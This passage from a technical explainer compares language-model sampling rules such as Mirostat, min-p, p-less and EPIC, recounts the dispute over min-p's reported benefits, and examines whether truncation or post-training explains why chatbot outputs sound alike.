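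These counts measure which words remain possible, and the study didn't include reader ratings of text generated with the floors. The main evidence from readers is Hewitt's comparison of document endings, which used a 2019 model.

### Steering towards a target

Mirostat, published in 2020, sets a target for the text's average surprisal and adjusts its cutoff after every token to stay near it. Suppose the target is 2 bits, the cutoff excludes tokens with a surprisal above 4 bits, and each adjustment is a tenth of the difference between the token's surprisal and the target. In the milk example, this cutoff allows *glass*, *bowl*, *cup* and *jug*. If the model draws *jug*, at 3.32 bits, the surprisal is 1.32 bits above the target, and the cutoff drops to 3.87. If it draws *glass*, at 1 bit, the cutoff rises to 4.1. A few more draws of *glass* raise it enough to allow *saucer* and *sink*.

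A fixed surprisal target doesn't adjust to how uncertain the next word is. Under these settings, 30 tokens in a row with almost no surprisal, as in a familiar quotation, would raise the ceiling to 10 bits. That is high enough to admit a wrong capital of France, even when the model is almost certain of the right one. Meister and colleagues avoid this by using the entropy at each step as the target. In their story test, Mirostat received the same average rating as human writing, 4.12, but its stories were more repetitive, scoring 0.34 for repetition against 0.28.

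Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) point out in *p-less Sampling* that the target and the size of the corrections also need tuning for each task and model. They add that the method assumes token probabilities follow Zipf's law, in which probability falls as a power of a token's rank.

### A floor that follows the top token

Min-p sampling sets its floor as a fraction of the most probable token's probability. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define the truncation set as

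A = all tokens v with P(v) ≥ b × P(top token)

and recommend a value of b between 0.05 and 0.1. With b = 0.1, the floor in the milk example is 0.05, so all six tokens stay. In the story opening with 100 equally likely tokens it is 0.001, and all 100 stay. After "The capital of France is" it is 0.092, and only "Paris" stays. Min-p therefore handles both of the cases that no single k could. But it is strict wherever the model is confident. After "My name", where GPT-2 gives *is* a probability of 0.96, a floor of 0.096 removes *was* just as top-p does.

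Min-p is mainly meant to make high temperatures usable. Temperature raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power 1/T, so applying min-p with threshold b after temperature keeps every token whose original probability was at least b^T times the top token's. With b = 0.1 and T = 3, a token needs at least a thousandth of the top token's original probability. This cutoff doesn't depend on the total probability of the tail, whereas top-p's does.

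Nguyen's team illustrates this with a sentence about a rainbow being caused by the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, which the model has to name. At a temperature of 1, the model gives *light* a probability of 98.3 per cent and *sunlight* 1.3 per cent. At a temperature of 3, *light* falls to 34.4 per cent, *sunlight* rises to 8.1 per cent and *water* reaches 3.4 per cent. Top-p then keeps all three, along with *moisture* and many other words. Min-p keeps only *light* and *sunlight*, because it drops any word less than a tenth as likely as the top word, and *water* is just below that cutoff.

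The team also tested Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The table gives the percentage it solved.

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Min-p's accuracy fell much less than top-p's as the temperature rose, but the best result in the table is top-p's at a temperature of 0.7. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 24.6 per cent at a temperature of 3 and top-p scored 0.5 per cent. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Min-p evidently kept the model coherent enough to pick an option, but it did no better than chance at that temperature.

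### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues also reported that min-p improved both the quality and the variety of text, and that people preferred its output on both counts. Their paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, which selected it for an oral presentation.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reexamined the data and disagreed. Schaeffer (2025) writes in a blog post of the same title that the work began when a doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all the sampling rules were about equally good, and that he could make any of them look best by choosing which results to present.

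The first dispute is about readers' ratings. Participants scored stories for quality and diversity at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, and the paper compared min-p with top-p. It left out the scores for sampling without truncation, which made up a third of the total. Its claim that min-p scored consistently higher rested on one test that pooled all the conditions, including some where top-p ran at p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and produces dull text.

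Schaeffer's team set those conditions aside and made 12 separate comparisons of min-p with the other two rules. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5 per cent significance level, but 12 independent tests of equally good rules would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. After a standard correction for this, min-p was significantly better in only one comparison, for quality against untruncated sampling at a temperature of 3. In written comments, more participants preferred untruncated sampling than min-p.

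The correction is strict, and min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons. The data therefore suggest a small advantage, but not the consistent superiority that the paper claimed.

Nguyen's team responded by adding the missing scores and running a new study with complete stories, more reading time and p = 0.9 or 0.95 for top-p. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p led in some conditions at a temperature of 2 or 3, but its stories scored higher for both quality and diversity at lower temperatures. A user who wanted the best or most varied stories would therefore choose a lower temperature, where min-p had no clear advantage.

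The second dispute is about tuning. A rule's best score tends to rise with the number of settings tried, because each score depends partly on luck. Schaeffer's team ran nine models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. When they compared the rules' best scores over equal numbers of settings, min-p matched the others or did slightly worse. Nguyen's team objected that the prompts had the wrong format for most of the models. With the format corrected, min-p did better than the other rules on two of 12 models.

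Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing sampling rules at the same temperature, arguing that users commonly choose a temperature first. That is reasonable for anyone committed to a high temperature, but it doesn't show that a high temperature with min-p beats a moderate one without it. Their own GSM8K results suggest the opposite.

The third dispute is about a test in which a language model judged creative writing. The test compared min-p and top-p with pure sampling rather than with each other. Nguyen's team reported a win rate of 52.0 per cent for min-p and 50.1 for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these were the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p. The other scores were 50.1 for min-p and 50.4 for top-p, which would have reversed the order. Nguyen's team had also tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p.

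The team withdrew its claim that 54,000 GitHub projects used min-p, a figure based on a search for the name "min-p". The main programs for running open models do include the rule, however.

Both sides accept that min-p and top-p perform about the same at low temperatures, and Schaeffer's team acknowledges that min-p may sometimes help at high ones. The software-repair test by Roush and colleagues, two of whom also developed min-p, is consistent with this. Only min-p still worked at a temperature of 1.5, but it did little better there than top-p and pure sampling did at 1.

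### Rules with less to tune

If the results depend so much on tuning, a rule without settings would be easier to judge. The p-less sampling of Tan and colleagues calculates its threshold from the whole distribution:

L = Σ P(v)²

Tan's team keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. They describe this threshold as the chance that a random guess is correct, if the model's probabilities are right.

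In the milk example, the threshold L is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.315, so the rule keeps only *glass*. A second version lowers the threshold by (1 − L) divided by one less than the vocabulary size. With six tokens, the threshold falls to 0.178, and the rule keeps *bowl* too. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the reduction is at most 0.00002, so the two versions rarely differ in practice.

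At a temperature of 1, p-less becomes greedy whenever the top token has more than half the probability. If the top token has 0.6, the runner-up can have at most 0.4, which is below the resulting L of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the rule removes it. The rule can also remove many good options from a flat distribution. If 100 story openings are equally likely, each has a probability equal to L and all of them stay. But if half have 0.012 and half 0.008, L is 0.0104, and the rule removes 50 good openings that together hold 40 per cent of the probability.

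The table shows how many tokens each rule keeps in the three examples.

| Rule | Milk (6 tokens) | Story opening (100) | Capital (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4 | 90 | 1 |
| Typical, τ = 0.9 | 4 | 90 | 1 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 1 (*bowl*) | 20 | 1 |
| Epsilon or eta, ε = 0.0009 | 6 | 100 | 81 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 6 | 100 | 1 |
| p-less | 1 (*glass*) | 100 | 1 |

Tan's team tested three instruction-tuned models at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. On GSM8K, the summary score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 0.932 with p-less, 0.924 with min-p and 0.870 with top-p. For Mistral 7B the scores were 0.562, 0.523 and 0.438. A rule that often picks the most probable token has an advantage on problems with one correct answer. The team also reports that people preferred stories written with p-less. This result matters more for the information-content argument because a story can continue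 in many acceptable ways.

Ding, Li and colleagues criticise top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature. In *Min-k Sampling* (2026), they propose a rule that cuts the token list where the logits drop sharply relative to one another. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so it doesn't change the relative drops. *Min-k Sampling* proves that the cut stays the same at every temperature and reports better text in tests that included human ratings.

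### Weighing what comes next

EPIC, a method by Ahmed and Singh, uses information that the other rules ignore. It multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on how open the text would become after it, and then rescales:

P′(v) ∝ P(v) × 2^(−α × F(v))

F(v) is the expected entropy, in bits, of the next few tokens if v is chosen. It resembles the future-entropy correction that Cao and colleagues proposed for entropy calibration, but it covers only a few tokens (four in one of the main experiments) and leaves P(v) unchanged.

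If the next four tokens would have 4 bits less entropy after *saucer* than after *sink*, an α of 0.2 makes *saucer* 1.7 times as likely relative to *sink*. Both words can still be sampled, because EPIC doesn't set any token's probability to zero.

Computed directly, this would require running the model once for every token in the vocabulary before each choice. Ahmed and Singh avoid that by adding a suitable random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total, which is known to be equivalent to drawing from the distribution. The entropy factor can change a total only within certain limits, so the program can skip tokens whose totals are too far below the highest. Ahmed and Singh calculate that about four tokens would need checking at each step if the model's average error is small. For each of these, the program averages the entropy along two to four short continuations,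 so one written token can still take dozens of extra predictions.

Ahmed and Singh set α much as Cao's team did, by minimising log loss on human text or on text from a larger model, and they prove a similar guarantee. However, the proof assumes that the preceding text is always human-written, so it doesn't cover a model continuing a thousand tokens of its own output, where calibration is worst.

A second difficulty is that EPIC uses one value of α for a whole task. A positive α always favours the continuation with less future entropy, and a repeating loop has almost none, so a positive α should reduce gibberish but make loops slightly more likely. A negative α should do the reverse. Ahmed and Singh nevertheless say that the method makes both repetition and gibberish less likely.

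The results are nonetheless better than those of the truncation rules. Ahmed and Singh had ChatGPT-5 compare each method's texts with texts written using min-p (b = 0.2 at a temperature of 1.5). They also used Self-BLEU to measure how similar the stories were, where lower means more varied, and tested accuracy on part of GSM8K.

| Method | Wins against min-p, stories (%) | Self-BLEU, stories | Wins against min-p, summaries (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
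|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 58 | 1.55 | 56 | 85.4 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 54 | 1.84 | 49 | 72.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 51 | 1.92 | 52 | 74.4 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 43 | 1.80 | 49 | 74.4 |
| Min-p | reference | 2.12 | reference | 75.6 |
| Temperature 1.5, no truncation | 0 | 0.69 | 2 | not tested |
| Greedy decoding | not tested | not tested | not tested | 79.3 |

EPIC's stories were more varied than those from any truncation rule and also won more often, a combination critics of truncation want. They were about as varied as the human stories. Untruncated text at a temperature of 1.5 was even more varied, but it was nearly always gibberish.

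The evidence for EPIC's quality comes mostly from one language model's preferences. Ahmed and Singh had it judge the same texts ten times, which measures the judge's consistency, not whether new stories would do as well. They also compared each method with min-p instead of with the other methods. Schaeffer's team criticised that design in the min-p study because a judge that prefers A to B and B to C may still prefer C to A. The gap between EPIC's 58 per cent and top-k's 54 per cent is therefore weak evidence that EPIC produces better stories than top-k.

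The GSM8K result doesn't depend on a judge, but the test was small. All ten accuracy figures that Ahmed and Singh report are multiples of 1/82, so the test probably had 82 questions, which would mean EPIC answered five more correctly than greedy decoding. The paper has no ratings from human readers.

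## Is truncation the reason today's chatbots sound alike?

Base models tend to write prose that is more surprising than people's, while chatbots tend to write prose that is less surprising. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, and that 59 per cent of the stories in one GPT-4 dataset open with "Once upon a time". Top-k and top-p could produce this sameness, but so could the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

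Instruction tuning usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

### How little truncation has left to remove

Suppose there are four equally good ways to open a joke. A base model gives one of them a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each. After instruction tuning, the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. These invented numbers illustrate how the two causes combine. The table gives the entropy of the choice in bits.

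| Rule | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 1.92 | 0.24 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 1.92 | 0.24 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Temperature 1.5, no truncation | 1.97 | 0.74 |

Top-p at 0.95 does not change the base model's distribution in this example, because it takes all four openings to reach 0.95. It makes the tuned model deterministic, because the most likely opening alone exceeds 0.95. Switching top-p off restores only 0.24 bits of entropy to the tuned model, whereas tuning removed 1.68. Without top-p, a user who asked the tuned model for 100 jokes would get the most likely opening about 97 times instead of 100.

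The difference grows with the number of choices. If a story depends on ten choices like this one, pure sampling from the tuned model picks the most likely option all ten times in 74 per cent of stories, compared with about one story in 9,500 for the base model.

Cao and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with their instruction-tuned versions. Like lowering the temperature, tuning reduced the entropy of the models' own text and raised their log loss on human text. The tuned models were therefore more predictable and covered human writing less well. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models changed more on both measures, but other families didn't consistently show this pattern.

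The largest tuned models now have too little entropy, so their text is more predictable than human writing, judged by the models' own probabilities. This weakens the main defence of truncation, that it removes surprise not found in human writing. Truncating these models pushes their average surprisal further below the human level, although it can still prevent an occasional nonsensical word.

### When the variety disappears

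Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tracked the loss of diversity through the stages of training. They used the Tulu 3 family, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage, and asked each copy to continue the same poems. They converted each poem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between embeddings, expressed as a percentage.

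The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4 per cent, which fell to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after preference training. Tuning therefore removed more than three-quarters of the measured diversity. Some of the lost diversity probably came from incoherent text, which also makes poems differ.

Which training stage reduces diversity most depends on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced three versions of the open Olmo 3 models, all of which went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Where the example answers came from only two other models, diversity fell steeply during supervised fine-tuning. With examples from many sources, it fell most sharply during preference training. On some tasks, nearly all the lost diversity came from removing wrong answers, but on others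 most of it was lost variety among correct answers, which is the loss that matters to critics.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example of this narrowing. After standard fine-tuning, a model asked ten times for a funny joke produced three in which atoms "make up everything" and four in which a chicken went to a séance to reach the other side. With TOFU, a method designed to preserve diversity, the jokes involved a duck in a bar, an alligator in a vest and a fisherman. The fisherman joke made little sense, so some of the added variety came with lower quality.

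### Why preference training favours the expected answer

People who compare answers may prefer familiar ones even when the alternatives are just as good, which Zhang's team calls typicality bias. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful than its alternative if it had the higher probability under a base model.

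The team models a rater's score as the answer's true quality plus α times its log probability under the base model. Preference training then maximises the score, subject to a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

P_tuned(y) ∝ P_base(y)^γ × e^(r(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here y is a whole answer and r(y) is its true quality. When several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's probability raised to the power γ. Since γ is above 1 whenever α is positive, the most typical answer gains probability at the expense of the others. This is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/γ.

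The team estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7. In the joke example, the favourite opening starts out twice as likely as each alternative. Sharpening makes it about 104 times as likely (2 to the power 6.7), which raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.97. The value of β is invented, and the team estimated α from average log probability per token instead of per answer, so real models may sharpen by a different amount. But the example shows that a mild preference for the familiar can almost eliminate the alternatives.

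Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because the Tulu 3 models' larger drop in diversity came during supervised fine-tuning, before they had learned from any ranked pairs.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence that chatbots resemble one another comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

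The team compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and values near 0 mean the texts are unrelated. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers drawn at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. Two Alibaba models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

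These results alone can't separate the effect of tuning from that of truncation, because every answer was sampled with top-p at 0.9. If a tuned model gave *river* a probability of 0.92 when choosing its comparison, top-p would have raised that to 1, and the model would have written *river* every time.

A second run tested much looser sampling, with top-p off, a temperature of 2 and min-p set to 0.1. If the software applied min-p after the temperature, these settings would keep all four openings in the joke example and raise the entropy to 1.15 bits. The looser sampling reduced repetition but left most of it in place, with 61 per cent of the similarities still above 0.8, compared with 79 per cent under top-p.

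### How similar is too similar?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs of answers are a poor baseline. A blurb for an invented religion and an answer about oxygen share no topic, so any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison.

Schaeffer and his team proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the Hivemind study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but the original comparison exaggerated it.

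Schaeffer's team also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of 750 answers, 80.5 per cent used the river metaphor and only 13.6 per cent used the weaver. Many other comparisons appeared in small numbers, and some answers offered several metaphors. The river appeared in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team shared with them. These results contradict the description of two clusters but confirm that models strongly favour one answer. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics the team tried.

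Neither team has a human baseline. The comparison of time with a river goes back to Heraclitus, so people might also choose it often. Schaeffer's team collected a small sample of answers from online workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Loosening the rule on tuned models

Raising the temperature can flatten a distribution that tuning has sharpened, but it also gives more probability to the tail. In the joke example, a temperature of 6.7 would restore the original proportions among the four openings. In the earlier example with 50,000 unlikely tokens, a temperature of only 2 gave them 97 per cent of the probability.

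Top-k with k = 4 would avoid this in the joke example by keeping exactly the four good openings. In practice, that approach would work only if the good tokens ranked above the bad ones and k matched the number of good tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested both conditions on 14 models.

In one test, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B model had to name a random US state. A rule that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, produced only valid answers and covered all of them equally. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary rules failed because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. The same rule didn't reach full diversity when the model had to write random digits.

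Stories are harder to test because nobody can list all the valid continuations. The team forced a model to use each candidate token, let it finish the text greedily, and had another model judge the result. Good candidates appeared far down the ranking, mixed with bad ones. Any cutoff therefore excluded some good tokens or admitted some bad ones, and larger models did only slightly better.

The team then compared how varied each rule's output was, using the best temperature and cutoff for each rule among the settings that kept at least 80 per cent of answers valid. They included an ideal filter that kept only tokens judged valid, but applied it only to the first two tokens.

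| Rule | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal filter for two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No truncation | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The scores varied widely between prompts, so the ranking of the rules is uncertain. Still, text without truncation was no more varied than text with top-p, and top-k scored higher than both, probably because it blocks nonsense at high temperatures and so lets the user raise the temperature further. Truncation can therefore increase the variety of usable text from a tuned model, contrary to what critics would expect. The ideal filter's higher score supports the critics' claim that cutoffs remove good words.

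Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that high temperature can't restore variety if probability falls geometrically with rank, even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one. They define diversity as the perplexity of the valid answers divided by their number, so 1 means that all are equally likely. In the joke example, it is 0.95 for the base model and 0.30 for the tuned one. If a text has m positions with more than one valid choice, its diversity is at most

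e^(−m × c)

where c approaches ln 2 as the share of invalid answers approaches zero. At that limit each position at least halves the diversity, so ten positions leave less than a thousandth. A distribution steep enough to give invalid tokens almost nothing also gives almost nothing to the second-ranked valid token.

In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried extreme temperatures on GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They scored 128 responses per request with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different responses a set contains. They counted only responses whose quality exceeded 95 per cent of the model's usual average.

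| Setting | Chat | Stories | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 | 4.01 |
| Temperature 3, k = 10 | 3.28 | 3.07 | 4.66 |
| Temperature 3, k = 20 | 3.46 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| Temperature 5, k = 20 | 2.15 | 0.03 | 4.99 |

Raising the sampling temperature helped a little in chat and with image descriptions. It failed badly for stories, because almost none of the responses were still good enough to count.

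### Asking for variety

A prompt can change which words are probable, so it can recover options that no sampling rule would reach. Zhang's team proposes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for five responses at once and a probability for each. The user can also ask for responses from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10. The method works with closed models because it needs no access to their next-token distributions.

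When asked in the ordinary way for stories with the opening "Without a goodbye," one model wrote three in which a woman named Elara vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed behind the turntables.

Thirty people rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

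| Task | Ordinary request | List of responses | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list worked nearly as well as asking for a list with probabilities. The model's earlier answers are in its context as it writes a list, so after a joke about atoms, another one becomes improbable and top-p no longer favours it. Zhang's team argues that asking for probabilities helps further because it calls for a distribution, and the model learned what that distribution looks like in its original training. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, the probabilities it gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

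Other comparisons show little benefit from asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to questions with many correct ones. It gave 92.8 per cent of the correct answers when the prompt asked for them all, and 87.2 per cent with verbalized sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling, giving 93.8 per cent compared with 92.4 per cent for the plain request. Geng and colleagues also found that a well-tuned list request often beat more elaborate methods.

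Zhang's team also varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On both models, verbalized sampling balanced quality and diversity better than an ordinary request or a request for a list, and adjusting the temperature as well improved the balance further. The method had mixed effects on quality, with some loss that was smaller in larger models.

Rewording a request can help too, although its effect on ideas is less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of rewording prompts such as "Write a metaphor about time." In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Within each model, this raised a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in, from 17.4 to 28.9. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the team didn't test whether the metaphors were any good.

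### Choosing ideas with dice

Even a list depends on the model's own preferences, so Geng's team moved the random choice outside the model. Gacha decoding asks the model which decisions will shape the response, such as a story's setting and narrator. For each decision, the model lists several options and a random-number generator picks one. Each new list takes the earlier picks into account, so if the setting is ancient Rome, the plot options might include gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate. The model writes the text once all the picks are made.

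A fair pick among eight options supplies 3 bits of information, so ten such picks would supply 30 bits without any randomness in the choice of tokens. The picks make the text surprising to a reader who can't see them, while each word can be quite predictable to the model, which has the plan in its context. The method therefore keeps the content surprising while still using a strict sampling rule to prevent poor word choices.

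In chat tests on Claude Opus 4.8 under the same quality condition, Gacha decoding's responses had a Vendi score of 10.6, compared with 5.3 when the model picked from its own lists. The model's picks clustered around the middle of each list. In another comparison with 256 responses per request, Gacha decoding was 7.1 times as diverse as ordinary sampling. It also remained diverse under greedy decoding on three open models, and often beat the other methods even when they used random sampling. Greedy decoding is the most severe truncation possible, so truncating tokens doesn't necessarily make a set of responses alike.

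Language models judged the quality of the chat responses and stories, so the result doesn't establish that readers would enjoy the more varied ones as much.

### Changing the training

Some researchers try to prevent or reverse the narrowing of the distribution rather than work around it with prompts. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some layers of a tuned model with the corresponding layers of its base model. On questions with many correct answers, this increased variety while precision stayed high, and the advantage remained in all three model families tested when the method was combined with verbalized sampling. The improvement from restoring base layers supports the view that tuning, not only sampling, caused the loss of variety.

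Developers also have a practical reason to preserve variety. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its better attempts, so the model learns little if all its attempts are the same. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce several distinct kinds of correct solution on demand. In mathematics and programming, this kept attempts varied during reinforcement learning, whereas variety collapsed with standard fine-tuning.

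The Olmo 3 study recommends drawing example answers from more models and in more styles. It also found that reinforcement learning can partly reverse the narrowing from preference training if developers drop the penalty for departing from the starting model, though the gain was modest.

### Models that reason before answering

The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that varied reasoning leads to varied answers. It could in principle, even if each answer is highly predictable from the reasoning before it, because a reasoning model's answer depends on that reasoning. But Geng and colleagues kept reasoning switched on for every model they tested, and ordinary sampling still gave much less variety than Gacha decoding. Across five Qwen3.5 models, answers to chat requests and image prompts became less varied as the models got better at following instructions.

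Reasoning doesn't seem to cause the sameness either. When written reasoning was suppressed in the Olmo 3 study, accuracy fell but diversity didn't recover, so the narrowing must lie in the trained model itself. The content of the reasoning may still matter. According to *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the language a model reasons in affects how varied its answers are, and sampling across several languages makes greater variety possible.

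### What users can still change

Users can't loosen truncation on many leading services. Anthropic rejects non-default sampling settings for some of its current models, and Moonshot AI fixes top-p for Kimi K2.6. Geng and colleagues had to leave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 out of their high-temperature comparisons because neither service allows temperature changes while the model reasons.

Other models let users set the temperature, top-p or both. Schaeffer and colleagues set both on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families and on Google models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For six slightly older Claude models, they set only the temperature, since Anthropic advises against setting both. On services that fix these values, prompting is the main way users can still get more variety.

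Closed settings also make it harder to learn why chatbots sound alike. Garcés Arias and colleagues collected text from GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku at default settings, alongside a much larger collection from open models. Their classifiers distinguished the two chatbots' text from human writing with an AUC above 0.98. Because the study ran these two models only at their defaults, the effects of tuning and sampling can't be separated.
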